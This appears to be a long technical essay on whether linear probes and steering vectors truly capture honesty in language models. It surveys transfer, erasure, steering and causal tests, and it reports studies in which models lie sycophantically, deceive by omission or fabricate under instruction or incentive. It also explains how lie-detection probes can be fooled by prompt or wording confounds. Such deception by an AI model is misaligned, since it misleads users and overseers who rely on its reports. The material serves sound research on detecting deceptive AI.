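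In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) recorded honest answers and lies from a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about twelve facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. He fitted a probe on each subject and tested it on the other two, and all six AUROCs were 1.000. This rules out a probe that had only learned something about capital cities. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short, direct question, so a probe that detected the prompt would also have scored 1.000 six times, as Nyoma acknowledges. In another experiment he changed both the model family and the way of eliciting lies, and the average AUROC was 0.821. That result counts against the prompt as the whole explanation more than the six perfect scores do.

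Changing one well-chosen test condition can expose a rival explanation that many changes of topic would miss. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that reached 0.985 on a two-way task. The probe fell to chance when the researchers fitted the direction on trials where the model answered honestly and tested it on trials where the model concealed what it knew.

It also helps to know how well random directions score. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied cases where Llama-3.3-70B denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it does know. Of its 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, whereas only 135 of its 2,000 honest answers were. Classifying replies by whether they deny knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A direction built from honest and deceptive characters scored 0.912, but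 about one random direction in forty scored 0.926 or more. Al Zami and colleagues then kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the direction scored 0.721, again within the range of random directions.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

The most systematic study of transfer comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They assembled true and false statements of five kinds:

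- **Definitional:** a triangle has three sides.
- **Empirical:** Paris is the capital of France.
- **Logical:** if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*.
- **Fictional:** Peter Pan can fly.
- **Ethical:** judgements about whether an action is wrong.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions to find out what it believed, then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a certain answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its original answer for the user's. In the honest controls, the user preferred the answer the model already believed.

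For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They labelled false statements as honest, because the user expected them, and true statements as lies. This labelling is disputable, but it helps distinguish rival interpretations. A probe for literal truth should score near 0 on these data, and a probe for following the prompt should score near 1.

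On Llama-3.3-70B, probes scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind they were trained on. Probes fitted on one of the five kinds of truth also transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe fitted on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the kinds of truth, as one would expect, since its labels ran against literal truth. Ying and colleagues also fitted a single probe on all the kinds together, and it did about as well on each kind as the best specialized probe.

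The 0.55 on expectation-inverted lying rules out a probe that tracks only literal truth and one that tracks only obedience. But a probe that tracks both could also score near chance, because the two would push its score in opposite directions. This is a serious possibility, because von Klinski and colleagues found that many truth probes also respond to obedience.

The model may still have a general honesty direction after such a failure, as Ying and colleagues explain. Many directions may separate the fitting data equally well, and the fitting procedure returns one of them. That direction may combine a general component with another that works only in the fitting data, as happened with the probe fitted on affirmative sentences. The score also depends on the model and the fitting settings. Truth probes scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of Llama-70B, before chat training,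 and 0.62 in the chat version. In the Qwen models, a similar gap appeared only with a stronger penalty on large probe weights.

The joint probe's success shows that some direction separates all the datasets, but not that they share a feature. Suppose that in one dataset honest answers have the activation (1, 0) and dishonest ones (−1, 0), while in another they have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A probe fitted on either dataset gives every answer in the other a score of zero, so its AUROC there is 0.5. Fitting a probe on both datasets together gives the direction (0.71, 0.71), which classifies every answer correctly. Probes are therefore perfect within each dataset, at chance across datasets, and perfect again after joint training, even though the datasets share no honesty feature. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be sums of specific ones.

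A better test is to leave one dataset out of the joint training and score the probe on it. Al Zami and colleagues did this with six datasets. Probes fitted on a single dataset averaged 0.732 on the others, while probes fitted on five averaged 0.850 on the sixth. Some of the gain may come from having more examples, but in the invented case above there would have been no gain. This result is therefore better evidence for a shared component than the joint probe's success on data it had learned from.

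### Removing a label from activations

For an erasure test, a researcher needs a transformation of the activations that stops linear probes from recovering the label. An early method of computing one is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Null It Out*:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label.
2. Subtract from each activation its component along the classifier's weight vector, so that this classifier no longer has anything to use.
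3. Fit a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until none does better than guessing the most common label.

One round of erasure may not be enough, as the six answers from the first worked example show. The direction that left the widest gap between honest and dishonest answers was about (0.71, 0.71). Removing it moves the honest average to (0.5, −0.5) and the dishonest average to (1, −1), and a second classifier can use the remaining difference to reach an AUROC of 0.67. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove gender from a set of word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85% accuracy.

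Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear erasure succeeds. They proved that no linear probe can improve on a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. For a yes-or-no label, this is the same as requiring that each number in the activation has zero covariance with the label. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets the condition while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared change. Its formula is:

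r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here *x* is an activation and μ is the average activation. *W* is a whitening matrix, which rescales and mixes the coordinates so that they all have variance 1 and none are correlated, and *W*⁺ reverses the whitening. *P* keeps only the part of a whitened activation that lies along its covariance with the label. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Subtract the average activation and whiten the result.
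2. Keep only the part that lies along the covariance with the label.
3. Reverse the whitening on that part and subtract it from the original activation.

For a yes-or-no label, LEACE removes a single whitened direction. In the six-answer example, it moves every activation along the mean difference, (3, 4), which brings the averages for both labels to the overall average, (1.5, 0). The simple erasure described earlier also makes the two averages equal, so it prevents linear probes from recovering the label, but its mean squared change is 7.6, compared with 6.8 for LEACE.

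Keeping changes to the activations small matters when researchers run the model on the erased activations to see what it can no longer do. Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from every layer of LLaMA-7B. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. This rules out the explanation that removing any equally large part of the activations would have done the same harm. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so anyone using only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

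### Which rivals survive an erasure

Erasure can rule out a rival interpretation of a direction only if information about the rival survives. Suppose a researcher erases the honesty label and a probe still recovers role play as well as before. The honesty direction then cannot have been a role-play direction, because removing it would have removed information about role play. If the role-play information disappears too, she has not learned which of the two the direction carries, because a confound that lies along the same direction is erased together with honesty.

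A probe's failure to recover honesty after erasure doesn't rule out any rival interpretation of the direction. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe refitted after LEACE must have an AUROC of 0.5 on the data used to fit the erasure. This would be true even if the labels were random. Testing a probe on new data can show whether the erasure generalizes, but not what the erased label meant.

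The researcher might instead erase role play and test whether honesty survives, but the result is difficult to interpret when the two are correlated in the data. In hospital X-rays studied by He and colleagues, 88% of the images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. Erasing the tube label removed some of the information about collapsed lungs, yet a classifier could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. They proved that this is partly unavoidable. When two yes-or-no labels are associated, an erasure that keeps a linear signal for one label cannot hide the other from linear probes both overall and within each class of the first.

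Erasing role play could therefore mislead a researcher in two ways. If honesty becomes harder to recover only because the two labels were associated, she may wrongly conclude that the honesty direction was a role-play direction. She may also think role play is gone when it is still readable among the dishonest answers. A method from He and colleagues reduces the problem by removing the unwanted label within each class separately, which recovered most of the accuracy lost in detecting collapsed lungs. Doing this for honesty would require enough honest answers given in character and enough dishonest ones given out of character.

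Al Zami and colleagues used erasure to rule out a rival explanation, but only for part of their data. They built a direction by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same written denial of knowledge. On all the answers about hazardous knowledge, the direction scored 0.865. Removing the component that distinguished denials from assertions lowered the score to 0.349, so the good result had depended on wording. On the replies that all used the same sentence, removing the component only lowered the score from 0.793 to 0.792, which rules out the wording of the reply as the explanation there. The lies and honest denials still answered different questions, though, so the direction may track something about the questions.

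All of this concerns linear information, so a model could still use a nonlinear representation of honesty after LEACE has removed everything a linear probe can read. Researchers have proposed nonlinear erasure methods, but *MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) describes general nonlinear erasure as an open challenge.

### Directions for some kinds of truth but not others

Ying and colleagues used erasure to look for truth directions of different generality. They first ran INLP on all their datasets together and found five orthogonal directions, each with high accuracy across the datasets. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a test where the model lies about insider trading. After removing these and other shared directions, they fitted probes on each dataset separately. Most of the resulting directions worked well on their own dataset but hardly better than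 chance on the others.

Ying and colleagues also used LEACE to erase one kind of truth at a time. Probes fitted on the other kinds still separated their own examples almost perfectly, but transfer collapsed between some of these kinds and persisted between others. They infer that the kinds of truth have overlapping sets of directions, and that most directions are common to several kinds but not all.

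These experiments show that a probe can transfer well even when there is more than one direction. A probe for definitional truth scored 0.99 on empirical truth, yet further directions remained after the shared ones were removed. The number of directions is less meaningful because it depends on the method. INLP can need many rounds to remove a label that LEACE removes in one step. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found that INLP weakened deception probes without uniformly destroying their signal. They consider this consistent with a representation spread over many directions, but it may also reflect how slowly INLP removes a label.

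An accidental pattern in a dataset would also produce a direction that works for only one kind of truth. If false logical statements often contained the word "never", a probe could learn to detect that word, succeed on new examples from the same dataset and fail on other datasets. A language model wrote most of the statements, and Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this may have introduced such patterns. The erasure experiments isolated directions that predict the labels of one dataset, but these may not be directions for a particular kind of truth.

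### When transfer and erasure are one measurement

Transfer and erasure look like independent tests. LEACE's formula implies that in one simple setting they measure the same thing.

Suppose each text in a set has two labels, A for honesty and B for role play, both standardized to have mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the activations are centred and whitened. Let *a* be the vector of covariances between the whitened activations and label A, *b* the corresponding vector for label B, and θ the angle between *a* and *b*.

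**Transfer.** In whitened coordinates, the least-squares probe for A has weights *a*. Its scores have a standard deviation of |*a*|, and their covariance with label B is *a*·*b* = |*a*||*b*|cos θ. B has a standard deviation of 1, so dividing the covariance by |*a*| gives the correlation, |*b*|cos θ. The squared correlation of the honesty probe with role play is therefore |*b*|²cos²θ.

In the same coordinates, LEACE erases A by subtracting each activation's component along *a*. This also removes *b*'s component along *a*, leaving a vector of length |*b*|sin θ. The best least-squares probe for role play on the erased activations therefore reaches a squared correlation of |*b*|²sin²θ.

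Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the two results add up to |*b*|². That is the squared correlation a probe for role play reaches before any erasure, and it does not depend on θ. If |*b*|² is 0.64 and cos θ is 0.9, transfer gives 0.64 × 0.81, or 0.518, and erasure leaves 0.64 × 0.19, or 0.122. The table adds approximate AUROCs, assuming that both labels are equally common and that scores are normally distributed with the same spread in each class:

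| cos θ | Transfer: squared correlation | Transfer: AUROC | After erasure: squared correlation | After erasure: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.640 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.73 | 0.480 | 0.91 |
| 0.9 | 0.518 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.50 |

A researcher who knows |*b*|² and the transfer result can calculate the erasure result without running the test, so running it should not make her more confident. The row for 0.9 also shows that transfer can be good even when there is a second direction. The honesty probe ranks role play with an AUROC of 0.93, but after honesty is erased, a new probe can still recover role play with an AUROC of 0.70.

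The angle may depend more on the dataset than on the model. If linear probes can recover both labels perfectly, cos θ equals the correlation between the labels. In Jayabahu's ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer were identical, so erasing either label would also erase the other. Adding rival trials changes the angle without changing the model.

The exact result holds only if both labels belong to the same texts, the probes use least squares, and the researcher measures success by squared correlation on the data that determined the covariances. She must also erase with LEACE and look only for linear information. Real tests usually break at least one of these conditions. For example, testing on new texts changes the covariances, and running the model after erasure measures its behaviour instead of a probe's accuracy. In such cases the second test can provide new information,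 though the two results may still be closely related.

Ying and colleagues found a related regularity. They compared probes using a cosine weighted by the covariance of the test data:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here *w*_A and *w*_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Across pairs of datasets, this number accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC after transfer (*R*² = 0.98). The ordinary cosine accounted for only 56%, because it gives thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary as much weight as the others.

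The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. For least-squares probes under the assumptions above, it equals cos θ exactly. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression and different texts for each dataset, so the derivation does not predict their 0.98, but it does make a close relationship unsurprising. Each dataset's own probe separated its labels almost perfectly, so agreement with that probe was nearly the same as agreement with the labels, which the AUROC measures. Al Zami and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, where the weighted cosine had an *R*² of 0.67 and the ordinary cosine had 0.41.

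Without labels, a researcher cannot use the weighted cosine to find out whether her direction will work on a new kind of dishonesty, because calculating it requires a good probe for the new dataset, and fitting one ordinarily requires labels. If she has the labels, she can measure transfer directly.

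## What steering and other causal tests can rule out

A direction can pass generalization and erasure tests even if the model never uses the information it carries. Causal tests measure the model's output, so they can rule out some rivals that probing cannot, such as a property that varies with honesty in the activations but has no effect on later layers.

### Steering, ablation and exchange

The main causal tests answer different questions:

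- **Steering** shows whether a direction can influence the output.
- **Ablation** applies simple erasure while the model runs. If a behaviour disappears, it depended on something the direction carried.
- **Distributed alignment search (DAS)** exchanges part of one example's activation with the same part of another's. It estimates how many dimensions carry an effect.

To run DAS, a researcher picks a number of dimensions, *k*, and pairs examples with opposite labels. She swaps the components of their activations that lie in a *k*-dimensional subspace, and training adjusts the subspace so that the swap flips the prediction as often as possible. She repeats this for other values of *k*. If three dimensions work as well as 32, three are enough to produce the effect.

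Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, note that researchers often cite steering, erasure and DAS together as evidence that a few dimensions carry a concept, although only DAS limits the number of dimensions. They applied all three to the difference between correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. They labeled answers by correctness, so the results apply to honesty only by analogy.

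| Test | Models | Result | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 6 | error rate moved by 2.8 to 10.0 percentage points | the direction can change answers |
| Erasure | 5 | the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 | linear detection depends on the direction |
| DAS | 5 | best scores with one to five dimensions | a few dimensions can carry the effect |

In the steering test on Qwen2-7B, the error rate was 0.56 without steering, 0.61 after a strong push towards incorrect answers and 0.52 after an equally strong push towards correct ones. That is a range of 9.1 percentage points, whereas a random direction moved the rate by 0.8 points and an orthogonal one by 0.3. This rules out the explanation that any push of that size would have had the same effect. The effect was still modest, since more than half of the answers were wrong even at the best setting.

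Cho and colleagues conclude from the erasure test that the direction is necessary for detection. But they measured a probe's performance, not the model's answers, so the test doesn't show that any behaviour depends on the direction. As with LEACE, a successful erasure should reduce the probe to chance. We can't infer the number of dimensions from that result, because removing one direction can be enough to produce it.

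The best DAS scores, at one to five dimensions, were only 0.01 to 0.03 higher than the scores at 32 dimensions. This supports the claim that five dimensions are enough at the layer tested, but Cho and colleagues leave open what those dimensions encode.

Because DAS searches for a subspace where exchanging components changes the output as predicted, it may find one that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose that honest activations are (1, 0) and dishonest ones (−1, 0), and that later layers use only the second number. The second number is always 0, so neither number accounts for the model's honest or dishonest behaviour. Exchanging the components along (0.71, 0.71) turns the honest activation into (0, −1) and the dishonest one into (0, 1). The output changes because the activations now differ in the second number instead of the first. Steering along (0.71, 0.71) would also change the output,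 because it changes the second number too.

### Many vectors with the same effect

Steering can also succeed with many different vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that one therefore cannot tell from behaviour which of them represents a concept.

For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers add them to get the log-odds of an honest answer. Adding (2, 0) to the activation raises the log-odds by 2, and so does adding (0, 2), which is at right angles to the first vector. Adding (3, −1) or (−1, 3) also raises the log-odds by 2, although these two vectors point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.6. Any two of these four vectors differ by a multiple of (1, −1), which has no effect because its entries sum to zero.

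For a real model, the argument uses the Jacobian *J*, a matrix that gives the rate at which each output score changes with each number in the activation. To first order, adding α*v* to an activation changes the output scores by α*Jv*. If *v*₀ is a vector that later layers ignore, then *Jv*₀ = 0, and:

*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*

The vectors *v* and *v* + *v*₀ therefore have the same effect. Adding any other multiple of *v*₀ to *v* also gives a vector with that effect, so there are infinitely many of them.

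The algebra is sound, but its premises hold only approximately in a language model. The Jacobian describes small changes and differs from one prompt to the next, so a single *v*₀ would have to leave the output unchanged on every prompt. A model also has many more output scores than an activation has numbers, so every vector may change the output at least slightly. It is safer to conclude that many vectors may have nearly the same effect.

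Venkatesh and Kurapath looked for such vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each of five traits, including truthfulness, they built a steering vector from the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts. They then added a random vector at right angles to it and compared the outputs on 100 new prompts, using automatic classifiers to score the trait. They measured the effect with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. With ten random vectors per trait, *d* averaged 0.119 on Llama and 0.131 on Qwen, both below the 0.2 threshold under which they treat outputs as equivalent.

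These small differences may mean that both vectors had the same strong effect on the trait, or that neither changed it much. The value of *d* cannot distinguish these cases because it compares two steered outputs, without an unsteered baseline. The random vectors also had a length of one, so adding them to the mean difference would hardly have changed it if it was much longer than that.

In a second test, Venkatesh and Kurapath replaced the mean difference with the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most. For sentiment on Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their effects differed by only *d* = 0.19. If vectors perpendicular to the mean difference have little effect on a trait, as the first test is meant to show, then a principal component of the same length should have had about half the effect of the mean difference, in the opposite direction.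 The gap between them would be 1.54 times the effect of the mean difference, so a gap of 0.19 would imply that the mean difference moved sentiment by only about 0.12 standard deviations. Alternatively, the perpendicular part of the principal component happened to have a strong effect of its own.

Their measurements of the raw output scores show that the added vectors affected the model's output. On Qwen, steering for truthfulness moved the scores by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of equal length moved them by another 118. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that 118 is less than 166, the distance between the scores produced by the steering vector and by a random one. But if those two vectors shift the scores by about 113 and 118 in unrelated directions, the resulting scores will be about 164 apart by Pythagoras's theorem, so almost any perpendicular vector would pass this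 comparison.

On prompts like those used to build the vector, *d* for truthfulness reached about 0.7. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variation in the classifier's scores, but *d* is calculated by dividing by that variation, so more of it would normally make *d* smaller. Their experiments therefore only weakly support the conclusion, though the algebra makes it plausible.

A study of deception offers better evidence because its steering vectors had large effects. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) gave Llama-3.1-70B a fact and a question about it. Some prompts told the model to be honest or to deceive, and others only described a situation with an incentive to deceive. Luikham built one set of vectors from the instructed cases and another from the spontaneous ones, using activations at the last token of the prompt. At layer 35, the instructed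 and spontaneous vectors for deception by omission had a cosine of 0.008, so they were almost exactly perpendicular.

Another language model scored the answers to the spontaneous prompts for omission, from 0 to 100:

| Steering vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructed deception | 17.4 | 49.7 | 75.5 |
| From spontaneous deception | 14.0 | 49.7 | 87.8 |

Both vectors changed the behaviour substantially and by similar amounts. Luikham steered at layers 19 to 32, so the cosine similarity at layer 35 gives only a rough idea of how similar the vectors were at the steered layers.

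### Which vector, and what its effect means

Non-identifiability concerns which vector produced an effect, which is a separate question from what the effect means. If two vectors are equivalent, later layers receive the same usable change from both, so a researcher can investigate whether that change concerns honesty without choosing between them.

The choice of vector matters when she wants to use it as a detector. In the two-number example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) steer equally well, but an activation of (0, 3) scores 0 along the first and 3 along the second. Successful steering therefore gives her limited reason to trust the same vector's scores. Even if a further constraint picked out a single vector, she would still have to find out whether it worked through honesty or something else.

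### Probes and steering vectors share their class averages

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the best direction for reading a property is also the best one for changing it. They compared a series of directions ranging from a discriminant to the mean difference. The discriminant gives less weight to dimensions where activations vary a lot among examples with the same label. To make the comparison fair, they evaluated every direction at the same level of side effects, measured by how much steering changed the model's predictions on 200 neutral sentences.

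Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in each of three models, 60 combinations in all. In 59 of them, the best steering directions were at least as far along the path from the discriminant to the mean difference as the best probing directions. They conclude that the best probe was not the best steering direction, but the count supports a slightly weaker claim because their criterion allows ties. At the main layer they studied, however, the gap was clear. The AUROC peaked between 0.96 and 0.98 near the discriminant and fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect.

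The size of the gap depends on the setup. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker used matching texts for probing and steering, the best directions ranked in the same order, but in one model a direction near the best probe changed truthfulness 1.3 times as strongly as the mean difference did.

A short calculation explains how the two directions can differ so much and still be closely related. Write Δμ for the mean difference, Σ_W for the covariance of activations within each class, Σ_h for their total covariance and π for the share of examples in one class. The discriminant is *w* = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ. The total covariance is the within-class part plus a part that comes from the gap between the class averages:

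Σ_h = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ

Multiplying both sides by *w* gives:

Σ_h*w* = [1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ] Δμ

Everything in the square brackets is a single number, so Σ_h*w* is proportional to the mean difference.

Suppose the mean difference is (4, 1), the two numbers vary independently within each class with variances of 8 and 1, and the classes are equally common. The discriminant is (4/8, 1/1), or (0.5, 1). It gives the second number more weight because the first is noisier. The total covariance matrix has rows (12, 1) and (1, 1.25), and multiplying it by the discriminant gives (7, 1.75), which is 1.75 times the mean difference. The cosine between the discriminant and the mean difference is only 0.65, yet we can calculate either from the other and the total covariance.

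A confound in the class averages will therefore affect both the discriminant and the mean difference. Suppose every dishonest answer in the fitting data came from a role-play prompt and no honest answer did. Renaming the labels "role play" and "no role play" would change neither direction, so the discriminant would detect role play and steering with the mean difference might induce it. Reading with one and steering with the other would not resolve the ambiguity, because both are computed from the same labels and averages. If dishonesty and role play only partly coincide in the data, both directions may still contain some of each.

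The calculation also affects how to interpret a failed steering test. Sadeghi and Becker tried assuming that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes behaviour. For truthfulness, this assumption predicted that a direction near the best probe would have 33% to 38% of the mean difference's effect. The measured figures were 21% and 25% in two models and 64% in the third. A probe can thus steer weakly because it points in a different direction from the mean difference, even if the model uses the property that the probe detects.

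### A probe whose direction had no effect

In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) found that ablating a working probe's direction had almost no effect on Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English. They gave the model prompts containing a falsehood, such as a question about the population of "London, capital of France". On 25 prompts it answered as if the falsehood were true, although the true name was still among the ten words its later layers ranked highest.

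Davide and Collovà then ablated several directions in layers 19 to 29 and counted how many answers became correct:

| Ablated direction | Correct answers restored | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| The false name | 11 of 25 | 22 of 25 |
| The true name | 0 of 25 | 12 of 25 |
| A random direction | 0 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| An unrelated word | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| A probe for false premises | 0 of 25 | 3 of 25 |

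They had trained the probe on 640 other prompts, and it classified premises as true or false with 77% accuracy. They conclude that decoding a property from activations doesn't show that the property controls what the model writes.

That general point is right, but this comparison of 0 against 11 is less decisive than it looks. The probe reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 but only about 61% in the layers where its direction was ablated, so the model may have used the information earlier. It is also unclear why removing that information should make the model's answers true. A model that recognized false premises would need the information to correct them, so ablation should mainly harm answers that were already right, and the model had already failed on these 25 prompts. The small number of changed outputs is better evidence that the direction did little in those layers. The direction for the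 false name, by contrast, is closely tied to producing that word, so it could affect the output more directly.

Luikham found the opposite mismatch. His best steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where a probe for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.53, close to chance. Probes did much better on response tokens. A vector may be able to push a model towards deception from a point where the activations don't yet show whether it will deceive.

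### Causal knowledge without a list of rivals

Egg's reply to Stanford is that causal knowledge escapes the problem of unconceived alternatives. Egg (2012), in *Causal Warrant for Realism about Particle Physics*, sets out the distinction behind this reply. He holds that any inference to the best explanation provides some support, which he calls theoretical warrant. It provides a stronger kind, causal warrant, if the explanation meets three conditions:

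- **Non-redundancy:** no other hypothesis agrees with the experimental results.
- **Material inference:** the conclusion is a concrete matter of fact, such as that a pebble in a shoe has made a toe sore, and not a law.
- **Empirical adequacy:** the explanation fits the phenomena.

The first condition seems to bring back the catch-all, because "no other hypothesis" includes those nobody has thought of. Like Stanford, Egg sets aside rivals that would lead to general scepticism. For the remaining rivals, he follows the philosopher Mauricio Suárez, who argues that scientists remove redundancy by controlled intervention. If they change one suspected cause and hold everything else fixed, they don't need a list of everything else. Egg thinks virtues such as simplicity can give a theory some support but cannot remove redundancy. Suárez adds that only causal evidence of the same strength can defeat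 causal warrant.

Steering experiments suit Egg's argument unusually well. A researcher can run a model twice on the same prompt, with the same random choices, and change only the added vector. Any unknown influence is the same in both runs, so if the outputs differ, the vector caused the difference. The researcher can then add random vectors of the same size to check whether any vector that large would have a similar effect. Egg's argument works for the claim "adding this vector at these layers changes these outputs" because the claim is concrete, fits the results and has no serious rival left.

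The honesty hypothesis is a different claim, because it concerns what the vector carries, and an intervention changes everything the vector carries at once. To prevent this, Harding requires interventions to leave other properties unchanged, but a researcher can hold fixed only the properties she knows about. Under Egg's first condition, the honesty hypothesis lacks causal warrant as long as another account of the vector predicts the same outputs.

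Luikham's instructed vectors show how such rivals arise. He labelled the instructed examples by whether the prompt called for honesty or deception. Adding the resulting vector for fabrication to spontaneous prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8. There are at least three explanations:

- **Honesty:** the vector makes the model less committed to saying what it believes.
- **Compliance:** the vector puts the model in the state that normally follows an order to deceive, and the model obeys.
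- **Tone:** the vector makes the answer more reassuring or more inventive, and false statements come with that manner.

The second and third explanations could hold even if the vector caused the change. The vector from spontaneous deception partly helps, because it was made from examples in which the model wasn't told to deceive. When Luikham subtracted it, 86.2% of the model's spontaneous fabrications changed to honest responses, compared with 96.55% for the instructed vector. But random vectors also changed 35% of them, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the model in any way. The situations in which the model chose to deceive may also have differed from the rest in other respects, such as the strength of the incentive.

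Causal tests can still lower the probability of rivals that nobody has conceived. In the earlier example, eliminating the listed rivals left honesty and an equally predictive catch-all at 0.5 each. Suppose that half of the catch-all's probability belongs to properties that the model represents but doesn't use, and that steering would certainly fail for those properties but succeed for honesty and the rest of the catch-all. A successful steering test then removes 0.25 from the catch-all, and the probability of honesty rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67.

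That figure is optimistic, because a vector can combine an unused property with a part that does affect the output, as in the DAS example. The other half of the catch-all consists of unknown properties that do affect what the model says. A successful steering test doesn't count against these, because it is just as likely if the vector represents one of them as if it represents honesty.

The researcher can separate honesty from a rival explanation of this sort only by measuring an output for which the two predict different results. If a vector lowers obedience, adding or subtracting it should also affect whether the model follows a harmless instruction, such as answering in square brackets. If it changes tone, it should alter the wording of true answers even when the model had no reason to give false ones. Luikham's judge rated answers for fabrication, omission and coherence, so we can't use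 its scores to distinguish these explanations.

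## How much confidence correlated tests can add

Suppose a direction separates honest from dishonest answers on new topics, role play can still be decoded after a researcher erases honesty, and steering along the direction changes how often the model lies. If each result favours the honesty hypothesis by a Bayes factor of 3, multiplying the three factors gives 27. But multiplying is correct only if the tests are independent in a particular sense, and tests of a single direction usually have too much in common to meet this condition.

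### What the tests share

| Shared ingredient | In generalization | In erasure | In steering | A fault that could let every test pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast texts | source of the direction | source of the activations and of the direction to erase | source of the vector, and often of the test prompts | the dishonest texts are also role play |
| Labels | decide which new answers count as dishonest | define what the erasure removes | define the two class averages | they record the instruction and not whether the model lied |
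| Layer | where the researcher reads the scores | where she erases | where she pushes, or close to it | she chose the layer where this direction did best |
| Model | same model | same model | same model | it obeys so reliably that lying and obeying coincide |
| Automated judge | labels answers that the model wrote | scores what the model writes after erasure | scores the steered answers | it mistakes a change of tone for dishonesty |

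Sharing these ingredients saves work and makes results easier to compare. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) deliberately used one pipeline to evaluate each direction as a detector and as a steering vector. For deception, they took 306 true facts and paired each with two prompts, one calling the assistant honest and the other calling it deceptive. They placed the fact after the prompt and cut off its last five words, so the activations came from identical text under both prompts. They used the mean difference to choose both the layer where they read the directions and the layers where they steered. One language model judged the steered answers, and they did not check its scores against human ratings.

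The directions did best on data that resembled the fitting data. On one outside test set, the prompt again made the difference between honest and deceptive examples while the answers stayed the same, and the best AUROC was 0.992. On another, the prompt stayed the same and the answers differed, and the best AUROC was 0.706. Bajwa and Poesio suggest this difference in design as an explanation, and add that their model, Llama-3.1-8B, may be too small to represent deception clearly. (A similar probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had scored 0.964 on the second set.)

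They also measured steering in two ways: they steered a transcript and asked the model whether the assistant in it had been deceptive, and they had the judge rate new answers that the model wrote under steering. On transcripts like the fitting data, steering with the mean difference made the model much more likely to answer "yes". On the two outside sets, the judge's average rating never moved by more than 1.4 points on a ten-point scale. A researcher who had only asked the model about transcripts might have reported a successful steering test.

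In a similar case, Cho and colleagues ran steering, erasure and DAS tests that all used the questions and labels of TruthfulQA, and for steering they added the probe's own weight vector. Qwen2-7B passed all three tests. But when they fitted a probe on TruthfulQA alone, its AUROC averaged only 0.66 on three other question sets, so the three passes had not shown that the direction would work beyond TruthfulQA.

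Repeating the tests on a second model may add less confidence than it seems to. Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes between models using a linear map fitted on neutral text, and the transferred probes achieved 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. If models organize their activations this similarly, a confound in the contrast texts will probably produce corresponding directions in both models.

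### Dependence matters most if the hypothesis is false

We should expect tests of a true hypothesis to agree, so agreement alone is not a sign of a problem. The problem arises when the tests' results would depend on each other if the hypothesis were false.

After a first pass, a second pass multiplies the odds on the honesty hypothesis by:

P(second pass | true, first pass) / P(second pass | false, first pass)

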